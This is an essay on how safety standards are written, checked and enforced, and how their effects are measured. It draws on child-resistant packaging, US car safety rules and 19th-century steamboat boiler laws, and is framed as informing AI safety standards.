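# What Makes a Safety Standard Successful: Cases from Engineering and Software, and the 2023 Call for Case Studies to Inform AI Safety Standards

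## What is a safety standard, and who writes, checks and enforces it?

A safety standard is a published set of requirements meant to reduce the harm that a product, process or organisation can cause. There are safety standards for water pipes, coffee pots, meat plants, chemical works and aircraft. Companies follow some standards by choice and others because the law requires it, and a voluntary standard can later become law.

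The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), use a narrower definition of "standard". Electropedia's *standard* (2013), an entry in the IEC's online dictionary, defines it as a "document, established by consensus and approved by a recognized body", which provides rules or guidelines for repeated use. This definition excludes a rule that a government agency wrote alone and a policy that one company publishes about itself. The wider definition, which includes both, is more useful for studying what reduces harm, since a regulator and a committee can set the same requirement for the same pipe.

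"Safety" also has a technical meaning. The *US/TAG Glossary* from WMIA, a machinery trade association, defines it as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm. Somebody therefore has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and a company can fully meet a standard while its product still sometimes hurts people.

ISO alone maintained almost 25,000 standards in 2023, according to Holden Karnofsky (2023) in *Seeking (Paid) Case Studies on Standards*. Many standards serve purposes other than safety, such as making parts from different makers fit together (compatibility) or letting customers know what they are getting (quality). Companies have a clear profit motive to work on those. Karnofsky distinguished them from what he called social-welfare-based standards, which companies adopt, sometimes under pressure, to show social responsibility. The categories overlap, because a compatibility problem can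 also be a safety problem. Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), mention an electrical plug that seems to fit the outlet but does not, which raises the risk of fire or shock.

By the spring of 2023, many people wanted safety standards for AI companies, but they disagreed about who should write them, whether outsiders should check the companies' claims, and how burdensome a standard could be before companies refused it. Karnofsky had the impression that standards usually take a very long time to catch on, and he thought transformative AI might arrive soon, so he offered to pay for case studies of how other industries had handled standards.

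### Three ways to write a requirement

A prescriptive standard sets what a manufacturer must build or do. For example, a standard for water pipes can specify the metal, its gauge and the pipe's diameter. Carnahan and Phelps, who call this a design standard, point out that if the standard requires copper, a manufacturer who has to comply cannot switch to stainless steel, however well the steel pipe would work.

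A performance standard for the same pipe would set the pressure the pipe must withstand and a test to show that it does. The manufacturer may then use any material, shape or process, as long as the pipe passes the test.

Management-system standards require an organisation to have procedures for finding and reducing its own risks, without specifying even the result it must achieve. Since 1996, for example, the US Department of Agriculture has required meat and poultry plants to list the hazards at each stage of processing, identify the points where they can control those hazards, choose their own limit for each point, monitor it, and keep records of what went wrong and what they did about it.

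Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, sort these types by when a rule intervenes in a company's work. A management-system rule applies while the company plans, a prescriptive rule while it acts, and a performance rule to the result. Coglianese and Lazer argue that the management type suits cases where companies differ a lot from one another and the harmful output is hard to measure. Meat illustrates the second condition, because the old inspection method was to look at and smell the carcass, which is a poor way to find microbes. The plant also knows its own machinery better than any inspector. The regulator gives up clarity, since people can disagree at length about what counts as good management.

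US policy leans towards performance standards. The Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees federal agencies, tells agencies in *Circular No. A-119, Revised* (2016) to consider how far a standard sets performance criteria instead of design criteria. Carnahan and Phelps recommend using performance criteria where possible so that standards do not impede innovation.

Critics of the looser types of standard say they demand too much of inspectors. An inspector using a prescriptive standard needs to know the methods it lists, while one using a looser standard may need to know every method a company could choose and how to judge the company's argument that its method is safe. Holloway and Johnson (2014), in *Towards Assessing Necessary Competence*, thought this seemed self-evident but still wanted evidence. They outlined a survey and some small experiments with aviation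 regulators, though they expected hardly any regulators to take part. Their paper leaves the objection plausible but untested. They also observed that commercial aviation had done very well with mostly prescriptive standards, which is a reason to be cautious about dismissing such standards as old-fashioned.

In practice, the types overlap. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, cites an example that an American court gave in 1988. A requirement that drivers be able to see in the dark is formally a performance standard, but it hardly differs from a requirement that cars have lights.

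In a later presentation, Coglianese classified rules using a two-by-two grid. One axis separates rules about means from rules about ends, and the other separates rules aimed at a single contributor to the problem from rules aimed at the problem as a whole. Prescriptive rules, such as an order to put up a warning sign in certain colours, address means and a single contributor. Management-system rules address means and the whole problem. Performance standards address ends and a single contributor. General duties, which make a company legally answerable for the harm without listing any steps, address ends and the whole problem.

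A performance standard tests one step in the chain of events that can lead to an injury, and the choice of step matters. A pressure test measures whether a pipe bursts, but a pipe that passes can still hurt someone if an installer fits it badly.

### From proposal to publication

ISO's procedure shows how a formal standards body writes a standard. According to ISO, the process starts with a proposal, and the national standards bodies in the relevant technical committee have three months to vote on it. The work goes ahead if a simple majority of the committee's participating members approve and at least five of them actively support it and nominate experts. Those experts usually form a working group and write the drafts, serving as individuals rather than as representatives of their countries. When they agree on a draft, it goes to the full committee, whose members comment and vote on it,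 through several versions if necessary.

The text then leaves the committee, and all full ISO members have another three months to vote on it. During that time, the national bodies show it to as many interested people in their countries as they can. The text is approved if at least two-thirds of the committee's participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against.

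Suppose a committee has 24 participating members and 60 countries vote. The draft passes only if at least 16 of the 24 members approve it and fewer than 16 of the 60 countries object. Countries that did not help draft it can therefore block it, even if all 24 committee members want it. A final yes-or-no vote, with the same two conditions, takes two months. These three ballots take eight months in total, not counting the time spent writing and arguing.

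Standards bodies differ in whom they consult on drafts. According to the AI Standards Hub, a British programme that follows AI standards, ISO and the British Standards Institution open drafts to public comment, while some bodies ask only their members or a selected group. The US federal government counts a body's output as a "voluntary consensus standard" only if the process was open and balanced, offered due process and a route of appeal, and ended in consensus, which the federal circular defines as general agreement and "not necessarily unanimity".

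Standards bodies generally review each published standard at least once every five years, according to the AI Standards Hub, because technology changes and the text may become outdated.

### Testing, audit, certification and accreditation

When a company says it follows a standard, a customer usually can't tell whether it does. Specialists call checking such a claim "conformity assessment". Carnahan and Phelps break it into steps, which are easy to confuse because people use the terms for them loosely.

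First, somebody gathers evidence. A laboratory tests a sample of the pipe. An inspector examines a product at intervals; ISO's *Conformity assessment* gives the example of a fire extinguisher. An auditor checks whether an organisation does what the standard requires. The auditor may be an employee of the organisation, a customer, or an independent third party. According to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a testing laboratory is independent when it has no interest in the company that supplies the product and no interest in the product as a user. ANSI considers third-party testing appropriate when, among other things, failure to comply carries high risks.

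A test report provides evidence, but someone must still decide whether it shows that the product meets the requirements, and put that decision in writing. A manufacturer can do this for its own product by issuing a supplier's declaration of conformity. When an independent body does it, the result is called certification. Follow-up checks, known as surveillance, show whether the statement is still true a year or two later.

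ISO does not certify companies. A company that advertises itself as "ISO certified" has a certificate from an outside firm that examined it against an ISO standard. ISO advises companies seeking a certificate to evaluate several of these firms before choosing one. Because the company picks its examiner and usually pays it, a certifier that wants repeat business has some reason to be lenient.

Accreditation is the main formal safeguard against this. An accreditation body examines a certifier or laboratory and recognises it as competent. Accreditation bodies belong to an international organisation, which since 1 January 2026 has been the Global Accreditation Cooperation, or Global ACI. *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launches as Global ACI*, from the United Kingdom's accreditation body, UKAS, reports that Global ACI brings together bodies and stakeholders from 142 countries and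 replaces two older organisations, one for laboratories and one for certifiers. Accreditation is not compulsory, and ISO says a certifier without it is not necessarily disreputable.

How much a certificate is worth depends on what the standard covers. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot tested against a standard that covers only the electrical safety of its cord. An honest and competent laboratory can pass the pot even if its heating element is dangerous. Certificates for management-system standards can leave even more uncovered, because they show that procedures exist and that people follow them, while the standard sets no limit on how much harm may remain. US food inspectors can partly get around this problem because they may take their own samples as well as read the plant's plan and records.

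### Who can make a company comply

A standards body cannot enforce its own standards. A company that ignores one faces no consequences unless another organization requires companies to follow it.

An industry association can write rules for its members and expel those who break them, which is called self-regulation. The association cannot enforce these rules on a company that never joined or does not mind leaving.

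Buyers in some industries refuse to sign a contract without a certificate. Government is a large buyer, and the circular's instructions to federal agencies cover purchasing as well as regulation. Insurers can charge more to companies that do not meet the standard, or decline to cover them. When a buyer or insurer requires a voluntary standard, it is effectively mandatory for a firm that sells mostly to that buyer or cannot operate without insurance.

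Courts get involved later, when somebody sues or prosecutes. A court may treat a well-known standard as evidence of what a careful company would have done, and Karnofsky lists a stronger defence against lawsuits among the reasons an AI company might sign up to one. Signing up also creates a legal risk, because if a company falsely claims to comply and a whistleblower or undercover investigator reveals it, the claim may amount to consumer fraud or securities fraud, even if the standard doesn't provide for audits.

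A regulator can act before anyone is hurt. The Department of Agriculture wrote the safety requirements for meat plants itself. Plants do not need the department to approve their safety plans in advance, but it can find a plant in violation if the plan falls short of the requirements or if the plant ships contaminated food.

Legislatures and agencies often make a privately written standard binding by naming it in a law or regulation, without copying out the text. Lawyers call this incorporation by reference. A 1995 US statute requires federal agencies to use voluntary consensus standards instead of their own unless doing so would be unlawful or impractical, and an agency that uses its own must report its reasons. "Voluntary" refers to the process that produced the standard, but a company that violates one after it has been incorporated is breaking the law.

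Incorporating standards by reference saves public money and uses private expertise, but it puts part of the law in documents that standards organisations sell. The Office of the Federal Register's *Incorporation by Reference Handbook* (2023) tells agencies to balance their duty to make this material "reasonably available" against copyright law. The Office keeps the official copies of standards named in federal regulations but does not distribute them. Its *Incorporation by Reference in the CFR* directs readers to the standards organisation or the agency concerned for copies.

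The U.S. Copyright Office's *Am. Soc'y for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc* (2026) summarises a federal appeals court's 2026 ruling on this problem. ASTM, a non-profit, funds its standards work by selling and licensing the standards. UpCodes, a start-up, had put ten of them online for free, all incorporated into a model building code that Philadelphia and other places had adopted as law. The court declined to order their removal for the time being because it found that UpCodes would probably succeed in showing fair use. It accepted that the public could lose out if ASTM's income fell so far that it stopped writing and updating standards, but said it did not yet have the information to judge how likely that was.

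By then ASTM had updated nine of the ten standards, but the 2018 edition of the building code still referred to the old versions. Those versions remain binding in any city that has adopted the 2018 edition until its lawmakers adopt a newer one.

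## How can anyone tell whether a safety standard worked?

A city that enforces the 2018 building code has adopted ASTM's standards as fully as the law allows, but this doesn't show that anyone there is safer. Adoption is the easiest measure of success because it only requires counting the companies, products or places that have adopted the standard. At least four other measures matter: whether people do what the standard requires, how much harm it prevents, whether its benefits are worth the cost, and whether it keeps working as technology changes. A standard can do well on some of these measures and badly on others.

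Seat belts show that manufacturers can comply with a safety standard while few people use the equipment it requires. US law has required carmakers to install belts in every vehicle except buses since 1968. According to *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research* (Maheshri and Winston, 2026), national belt use was still only 19% in 1985. The protection depended on drivers wearing the belts, so an inspector who checked only the factories would have greatly overestimated how well the standard was protecting people.

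Most people consider a safety standard successful if it reduces harm. This reduction is hard to measure because nobody observes what would have happened without the standard (the counterfactual). Where failures are very rare, as in flight software, there may also be too few to compare.

A standard can prevent harm and still cost too much. *Economics Applied to Standards* (Weber and Cassard, 1980), a guide to the literature for the agency now called NIST, describes several ways to compare a standard's benefits with its costs. Benefit-cost analysis puts both in dollars, which means putting a price on a life. Cost-effectiveness analysis avoids this by calculating the cost of each unit of benefit. A standard that prevents 15 deaths a year for $30 million costs $2 million per death prevented, and officials can compare that with what the same money would achieve elsewhere. When the benefit is a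 lower chance of a catastrophe, analysts use benefit-risk analysis, which deals with probabilities.

A standard's durability can only be judged later. A test that suits one decade's products and users may suit the next decade's poorly, and a standards body may need many years to change it.

### What would have happened anyway

Suppose deaths in an industry fall from 100 a year to 60 after it adopts a standard. The number of deaths the standard prevented each year could still be far from 40.

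Deaths may already have been falling before a standard took effect. Among people in American cars and light trucks, the death rate per mile fell by 81% between 1960 and 2012, according to *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (Kahane, 2015), a report for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which writes the US car safety standards. Kahane estimated that safer vehicles and greater belt use cut the risk by 56%, and that everything else, including new motorways, campaigns against drunk driving, faster ambulances, and a falling share of young drivers, cut it by 57%. The two effects multiply. The first left 44% of the risk, and the second left 43% of that, or 19% of the original risk. Someone who compared only the first and last years would credit the vehicles with the whole 81%.

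Safer companies may also join first. If careful firms can get a certificate more easily than careless ones, certified firms will have fewer accidents even if certification changes nothing. The same problem affects studies of individuals. Maheshri and Winston cite evidence that drivers who wear seat belts are less likely to speed or drive drunk, so some of the difference in safety between belted and unbelted drivers comes from how they drive rather than from the belt.

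Some standards codify what most companies already do, so they can have near-perfect adoption and compliance from the first day but prevent very little harm. In the 1960s, for example, American carmakers fitted stronger door locks, latches and hinges under industry standards that the government later incorporated into a federal one. Kahane estimates that these parts saved 1,127 lives in 2012. Not all of those lives saved can be attributed to the federal standard, although it may have stopped some manufacturer from going back to cheaper locks.

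People who feel protected may take more risks, which is called risk compensation. For example, a driver with good brakes may follow the car in front more closely. Laboratory crash tests miss this because they use dummies and don't measure how wearing a belt changes the way people drive. The extra risk can also fall on others, such as pedestrians, so a study that counts only harm to the people a standard protects may miss it too.

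A common way to deal with existing trends is to find a comparison group that did not adopt the standard. Suppose deaths there fell from 100 to 75 over the same years. The method called difference-in-differences subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the group with the standard:

(60 − 100) − (75 − 100) = −15

Annual deaths fell by 40, but they would probably have fallen by 25 anyway. The standard therefore probably prevented 15 deaths a year, or 20% of the 75 expected without it.

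The calculation assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend if neither had adopted the standard. If the adopters were already improving faster, the standard did not cause all of the 15. If companies in the comparison group copied parts of the standard without signing up, 15 is too low.

The starting levels matter as well. Suppose deaths in the comparison group had fallen from 200 to 150, a drop of 50, or 25%. An analyst who expects deaths to fall by the same number in both groups would predict 50 deaths among the adopters and conclude that the standard caused 10 extra deaths. One who expects the same percentage fall would predict 75 and conclude that it prevented 15. An analyst can't tell from the data which conclusion is right without some view of why deaths were falling.

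### Child-resistant packaging

In 1970, the US Congress passed a law on packaging for household poisons. It called for packages that children under five would find significantly difficult to open but normal adults would not find difficult to use properly. Regulators required such packages for aspirin in 1972 and for oral prescription drugs in 1974. The requirement is a performance standard, and its tests use children and adults.

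The US Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Testing procedure for special packaging* (2015) sets out the tests. Children aged 42 to 51 months work in pairs, usually at their nursery school. A tester gives each child a closed package and asks them to open it. After five minutes, the tester opens another package in front of them without explaining how, tells them they can use their teeth, and gives them five more minutes. To pass, a package must keep out at least 85% of the children in the first five minutes and at least 80% over the full ten minutes, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2015).

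Testing starts with 50 children. The package passes immediately if no more than 3 of them open it in the first five minutes and no more than 5 in the full ten. It fails if 11 or more open it in the first five minutes or 15 or more overall. If the result falls in between, testers add another 50 children at a time, up to a total of 200. The limits for 200 children are 30 openings in the first five minutes and 40 overall.

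The adult panel consists of 100 people aged 50 to 70. Each has five minutes to open and close a package by following the printed instructions, then one minute to do the same with an identical package. At least 90 of the 100 must succeed.

The two tests conflict because a cap that no child can open may also be too hard for many adults. The standard therefore accepts some failures in both tests. A package is legal even if up to a fifth of the children can get into it within ten minutes, so "childproof" is inaccurate.

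In *The safety effects of child-resistant packaging for oral prescription drugs*, Rodgers (1996) calculated the yearly death rate from accidentally swallowing these drugs among children under five from 1964 to 1992. He used a time-series regression, which estimates how a rate changes over time in relation to several factors at once, to isolate the effect of packaging from 1974 onwards. The Los Angeles Times' *Child-Resistant Packaging a Proven Lifesaver* (1996) reported the result as a 45% decrease in yearly deaths, or about 460 lives saved since 1974. CPSC staff raised the estimate to about 700 lives by including aspirin. According to CPSC's *Child Resistant Packaging Saves Lives*, this figure allows for the general fall in accidental child deaths and for changes in how much of each medicine people used.

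Rodgers worked for the commission, which had an interest in showing that its rule worked. The estimate could still be right, and ten years of data from before the rule is a reasonable basis for estimating a trend. But the study had no comparison group of American children whose medicines came in ordinary bottles, so the result depends on the regression including every other relevant change after 1974, such as any improvement in emergency treatment for poisoning.

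In 1984, the economist W. Kip Viscusi had found that the caps had no significant effect on aspirin poisoning rates and that the trend in children swallowing painkillers had turned upwards since 1972. He argued that parents had become less careful with medicines because they thought the packaging would protect their children, which he called a "lulling effect". Some also left caps off because they were hard to open. On his account, the carelessness spread to products that the rule did not cover, so the standard may have caused some poisonings.

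Viscusi and Rodgers could both be partly right. Viscusi looked at poisonings, while Rodgers looked at deaths, which are much rarer and depend on what a child swallows and how much. Rodgers also counted only deaths from prescription drugs, so he would have missed any extra poisonings from unregulated products. But painkiller poisonings could have risen after 1972 for reasons other than careless parents, such as more painkillers in the home. Viscusi inferred that parents had become less careful from the pattern of poisonings, which is weaker evidence than observing how they stored their medicines.

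Later evidence supports one part of his account, that the caps often failed to protect children because adults found them too hard to use. CPSC's *Requirements for the Special Packaging of Household Substances* (1995) describes a survey of about 3,000 consumers. Of the 313 who left the cap off, 42% cited difficulty using the package, as did 59% of the 232 who had replaced the cap with an ordinary one. In a study of medicines that young children had swallowed, 17% of the medicines had come in child-resistant packaging that nobody had closed properly, and another 40% had not come in such packaging.

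Some of these gaps were legal. Congress had worried about elderly and disabled people, so a manufacturer can sell one size of a non-prescription product in an ordinary package, and a patient can ask the pharmacist for an ordinary bottle. Other gaps were violations. According to CPSC's *Child Resistant Containers Save Children's Lives*, a 1986 survey indicated that pharmacists sometimes did not know the law required the caps. In *Accidental ingestions of oral prescription drugs*, Jacobson, Rock and colleagues (1989) used interviews from spring 1986 about 1,866 incidents and found that 35% of the toxic drugs children swallowed at home belonged to someone outside the immediate family, most often a grandparent.

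The original adult panel had nobody over 45. Its members had five minutes to open and close the package, so someone who struggled for four minutes counted as a success. When the commission asked 800 people aged 18 to 45 about packages that had passed this test, between 22% and 64% found them difficult to use at home, depending on the type of package.

Fixing this took 15 years. The commission announced in 1983 that it was considering changing the test, proposed a panel of older adults in 1990, and issued the final rule in 1995. Manufacturers did not have to meet the new adult test until January 1998. Industry groups had asked several times for more time to comment, and a newly formed coalition raised further objections just after the commission approved the final text in early 1995.

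Safe Kids (2020), a child-safety organisation, reported that unsafe storage remained the main reason young children got into medicines and that homes contained more medicines than they had a few decades earlier. A cap that works as well as it did in 1974 therefore has more opportunities to fail.

### Federal car safety standards

The first US federal motor vehicle safety standards took effect in January 1968. According to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, the government in those years required features such as seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, penetration-resistant windshields, and dual braking systems. Engineers expected these to save many lives.

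Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, argued that drivers' reactions to safety regulation had been overlooked. A safer car makes an accident less harmful to the driver, so economic theory predicts that people will drive somewhat faster or less carefully. Peltzman concluded that this riskier driving had cancelled out the benefit of regulation. The Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) quotes the finding he was most confident about, that regulation "has not affected the highway death rate". He thought fewer people inside cars were dying per accident, but drivers were causing more accidents and killing more people outside their cars.

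Peltzman estimated the standards' effect from statistics, without observing anyone driving. His equations related past death rates to economic conditions and other factors. He used them to predict what the rate would have been without the standards, then compared the prediction with the actual rate. He also ran cross-sectional analyses, which look at differences at one point in time. The prediction is reliable only if the equations were right and the old relationships still held after 1968.

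Several researchers disputed Sam Peltzman's conclusion that drivers had offset the gains from auto safety regulation. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* reconstructed his time-series equations and found them too unstable to use for prediction. It also argued that he had chosen some variables arbitrarily and omitted important ones, and that his conclusions about young drivers did not match their actual accidents. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated the basic model with better data and found little or no sign of offsetting.

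Deaths outside the car provide a more direct test, because Peltzman's explanation requires them to rise. Robertson (1981), in *Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States*, examined 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes from 1975 to 1978, allowing for the type and age of each vehicle. Cars that met the federal standards had substantially fewer occupant deaths per mile. They were also in somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Robertson estimated that the standards prevented about 37,000 deaths in those four years. People who buy newer cars may drive more carefully anyway, so the evidence is not conclusive, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that riskier driving cancelled out the whole benefit.

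Timing may explain part of Peltzman's result. Many cars built before the standards were still on the road in the mid-1970s. Safety technology prevented only about 5% of the occupant deaths that would otherwise have happened in 1972, according to Kahane's figures. An effect that small is hard to detect in a national death rate that also changes with the economy and the number of teenagers learning to drive.

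Kahane estimated that vehicle safety technologies saved 613,501 lives from 1960 to 2012. He combined records of individual deaths with estimates of how well each technology works. NHTSA had produced those estimates in 82 evaluations since 1975, mostly by comparing crashes of vehicles built just before and just after their model received the technology.

He illustrates the method with 1,000 drivers who would die in head-on crashes in cars with 1960 technology. Energy-absorbing steering columns cut these deaths by 12.1%, to 879. Lap-and-shoulder belts cut the remaining deaths by 42%, to 510, and frontal air bags cut those by 25.3%, to 381. Together, the three technologies save 619 of the 1,000 drivers.

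Records of deaths do not include the people a technology saved, so Kahane works backwards from the recorded deaths to estimate how many people would have died without it. Government records might show that 381 belted drivers died in such crashes in 1999 models with all three technologies. The estimated number of deaths rises to 510 without air bags, to 879 without belts as well, and to 1,000 with rigid steering columns too. He would infer that the three technologies saved 619 people. He repeated this for every recorded death of a car or light-truck occupant from 1975 to 2012 and extended the model back to 1960. Removing the technologies in a different order would give the same total but divide the credit among them differently.

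This method assumes that people would have driven the same distances, on the same roads and in the same way, if their cars had been more dangerous. Peltzman disputed this assumption. Kahane's figure can't refute him, because the assumption excludes most of the behaviour he was writing about.

Maheshri and Winston make a related objection to the wider research that relies on crash records. A driver's chance of dying is the chance of crashing multiplied by the chance of dying in the crash. Researchers can estimate the second number from crash records but not the first, because drivers who avoid a crash never appear in them. Tests and studies of this kind find that belts reduce deaths by 40% to 60%.

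Studies of whole states find much smaller reductions in deaths. States introduced compulsory seat belt laws at different times, so researchers could compare deaths in states with a law to deaths in states that did not yet have one, as in the difference-in-differences example. Maheshri and Winston put the reduction in these studies at around 10%. They find this estimate more credible because the state totals include the effects of any change in how people drive.

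Risk compensation alone probably can't explain such a large gap. If belts cut the chance of dying in a crash by 45%, belted drivers would have to crash about 64% more often for their overall risk of death to fall by only 10%. Maheshri and Winston also blame selection, since careful people are more likely to wear belts, and they acknowledge that the studies do not all measure the same quantity. The effect of a law that persuades some people to buckle up differs from the effect of a belt on its wearer.

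As a rough check, they also note that belt use rose from about 70% in 2000 to 92% in 2023, while road deaths fell by only about 2%, which they consider closer to the smaller estimates. This result depends heavily on the final year. In Kahane's data, deaths of car and light-truck occupants fell by about a third between 2000 and 2012, from 32,241 to 21,696. Neither comparison separates the effect of belts from everything else that changed.

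The state studies still find that belt laws save lives, which is evidence against a complete offset. It is less clear how much of the engineering benefit remains in real traffic.

Even if the estimate of 613,501 lives saved is accurate, federal standards did not save all of them. Kahane counted lives saved by technologies, including equipment that carmakers installed before a standard required it and improvements that no standard required, such as changes prompted by crash-test ratings. His total includes about 1,800 lives saved from 1960 to 1967, before the standards existed. Maheshri and Winston note that carmakers were already steadily adding air bags when the government required them in 1998, so many of the people saved by air bags might have been saved without the rule, though perhaps later and mostly among those who could afford cars with air bags.

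State laws deserve some of the credit too. Lives saved per year rose from under 5,000 in 1984 to over 11,000 in 1988, as states began making drivers wear the belts that the federal standard had required in cars years earlier. Belts accounted for more than half of the lives saved in 2012.

The costs are also in dispute. Maheshri and Winston argue that earlier evaluations ignored the loss to motorists who had to pay for devices they valued at less than the price, and the time and bother of fastening a belt. In a 1984 Gallup poll, nearly two-thirds of the public opposed compulsory belt laws, and about a third of motorists still did not wear belts in 1995, when 49 states had some kind of law. For this reason, Maheshri and Winston think the laws came too early. But they accept that few motorists today lose out, on balance, from wearing a belt, so a standard that fails a cost-benefit test when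 introduced may pass one a generation later.

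## How did boiler codes reduce explosions?

Congress passed the first US federal safety law, which covered steamboat boilers, in 1838, 130 years before the first car standards. It passed a much stricter one in 1852. Neither law covered factory boilers, whose owners later came under pressure from insurers, state legislatures and a code written by a private engineering society.

### Why boilers burst

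James Watt's engines used steam at 5 to 15 pounds per square inch (psi). Higher pressure would have given more power at lower cost, but Watt thought the risk of explosion was unacceptable. Soon after his patent expired in 1800, other engineers built high-pressure engines, and steamboats were the first to use them widely. The computer scientist Nancy Leveson tells this history in "High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software", an article in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021).

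A boiler holds water far above its normal boiling point, so if the shell splits, much of that water turns to steam at once. *Steam*, a boiler maker's handbook, cites an estimate that a plain cylindrical boiler at 100 psi stored enough energy to launch it more than three and a half miles into the air.

Engineers added a valve that let steam out when the pressure got too high and a lead plug that was supposed to melt when the boiler got too hot, but explosions kept increasing. Leveson gives two reasons: the designers did not understand what happened inside a boiler, and they assumed operators would be careful, when many had little training and could get more work out of the engine by overriding the devices.

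On the western rivers, mainly the Mississippi and its tributaries, the usual problem was low water. The pump that fed the boiler ran off the main drive shaft, so it stopped whenever the boat did. Crews kept the fire going at landings to save time, so the boiler kept making steam without taking in fresh water. Parts of the iron exposed to the fire then had no water to cool them, and they weakened as they heated. According to a U.S. Congress document, 207 of 272 known accidents happened on the western rivers, where boats tilted at their many stops, which could leave the flues (the pipes carrying hot gas through the boiler) bare of water.

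River engineers knew that explosions were linked to low water, but they did not know why. One popular theory was that the water broke down into hydrogen and oxygen, and the hydrogen exploded. Another was that cold water pumped into a boiler full of very hot steam flashed into vapour and burst the shell.

After an explosion on the steamboat *Helen McGregor* killed about 60 people near Memphis in 1830, the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a society for applied science in Philadelphia, to investigate. Historians consider this the first federal research grant. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) describes the work, which ran from 1831 to 1836 and included blowing up test boilers in a quarry. The team found that water did not break down into its elements inside a boiler, and that injecting water into hot steam lowered the pressure, with more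 water lowering it further. They also found that a boiler could explode without a sudden rise in pressure. This helps explain why safety valves had worked less well than people hoped, since overheated iron can fail at a pressure too low to open the valve.

The findings spread slowly. The Institute's journal published the report in instalments, and the separate printing ran to only 500 copies. Many people on the rivers probably first learned of the results in 1849, when the Commissioner of Patents had 10,000 copies printed of a report that included long extracts.

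### The steamboat acts of 1838 and 1852

Alabama began requiring steamboat inspections in 1826, and Louisiana, Indiana, Kentucky, Illinois and Wisconsin passed similar laws over the next decade. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* calls these laws virtually ineffective because each applied only to travel within one state. Opponents of federal regulation in Congress argued that owners could look after safety themselves. Senator Thomas Hart Benton, who helped defeat one bill, said he had never had an accident and always asked whether the machinery was in good order when he boarded.

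The House changed its mind in April 1838, when the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people. Under the act Congress passed that year, federal judges appointed inspectors who had no financial interest in making engines or boilers. Owners had to have the boilers inspected every six months and the hull every year, and those who didn't could lose the boat's licence and pay a $500 penalty, according to a court opinion in Federal Cases.

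The act did not say what an inspector should look for. An inspector's only income from the job was the $5 that owners paid for each inspection, so an inspector who turned boats away earned less. Langlois and colleagues describe the inspections as often perfunctory or fraudulent, and even an honest inspector could not tell that a boiler was weak by looking at it. The act also made an explosion evidence of negligence in court, but few victims sued, partly because many owners had too little money to be worth suing.

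The 1852 act created a federal Steamboat Inspection Service and had the government pay for inspections. Nine supervising inspectors oversaw the local inspectors (Stein, 1992, *Steamboat Regulatory Documents*). Every year, an inspector had to fill each boiler with water and pump it up to one and a half times its working pressure. Since the act capped working pressure at 110 psi, a boiler at the limit had to hold 165 psi. The test is fairly safe because cold water hardly expands when a shell cracks.

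The act also required enough feed water, boiler iron stamped with its quality, and a second safety valve in a locked case where the crew could not tamper with it. Inspectors could refuse a licence to an unfit engineer or pilot. But ferries, tugs, towing boats and all steamers under 150 tons were exempt, as Scientific American's *Steamboat Inspectors* pointed out at the time.

The historian John G. Burke, in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966), presented the acts as a victory of public pressure and scientific knowledge over the belief that owners' self-interest would keep passengers safe. Leveson, who draws on him, writes that the 1852 act corrected the problems with steamboat boilers. Langlois and colleagues doubted that the rivers had been getting more dangerous before the acts. River traffic was growing very fast, so they estimated how far passengers and crew travelled each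 year and divided explosions and deaths by the distance. Combining their yearly figures gives these totals for the western rivers:

| Years | Explosions | Deaths | Person-miles travelled (billions) | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1831–38 | 63 | 735 | 3.0 | 21 | 246 |
| 1839–52 | 151 | 1,557 | 16.9 | 9 | 92 |
| 1853–60 | 47 | 578 | 20.8 | 2.3 | 28 |

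The 1838 act probably wasn't a success, although both acts look like successes in a simple before-and-after comparison. Travel was already getting safer, and 1838 was an exceptionally bad year, with twice the previous year's death rate. Legislatures tend to act after bad years, and the next year is usually better whatever they do. Langlois and colleagues found no significant effect of the 1838 act after controlling for the existing trend, the age of the boats and how crowded they were.

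The 1852 act appears to have reduced explosions. The death rate in 1852 was only moderately above the average of the previous seven years, so a return to normal can't explain much of the drop that followed. Langlois and colleagues projected what the explosion rate would have been from 1853 to 1860 if the earlier pattern had continued. Their projection implies about 131 explosions for the actual traffic in those years, compared with the 47 that occurred.

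The actual rate was 77% below the projected rate in 1853 but only 42% below it in 1860, because the projected rate kept falling. Some of the act's effect may therefore have been to make owners adopt improvements a few years earlier than they otherwise would have.

Three of those improvements were already spreading when Congress acted. Wrought iron was replacing cast iron in the ends of boilers, and glass gauges let engineers see the water level. Most importantly, boats were adopting the "doctor pump", which could feed the boiler while the boat was docked. Langlois and colleagues tried to separate the law's effect from that of the pumps by rerunning the analysis as though the change had come in a different year. They found no significant effect for 1848 or 1850, and weaker effects for 1854 and 1856 than for 1852. These results support the act as the explanation, but they are not decisive,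 because there are only eight years of data after the law and the pumps were spreading at the same time. The two explanations also overlap, because a law requiring adequate feed water gives owners a reason to buy a better pump.

Langlois and colleagues suggest that federally funded research may have improved safety more than the regulations did. They have less evidence for this because their statistical model doesn't measure how widely the Franklin Institute's findings spread.

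The death figures also depend on the year the series ends. In 1865 the steamer *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi and killed more than 1,800 people, according to HSB's *The History of Hartford Steam Boiler*. That is about three times as many as died in all the western river explosions of 1853–60. The number of explosions is a steadier measure of the act's effect because it does not depend on how many people were on board.

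### An insurer that inspected boilers

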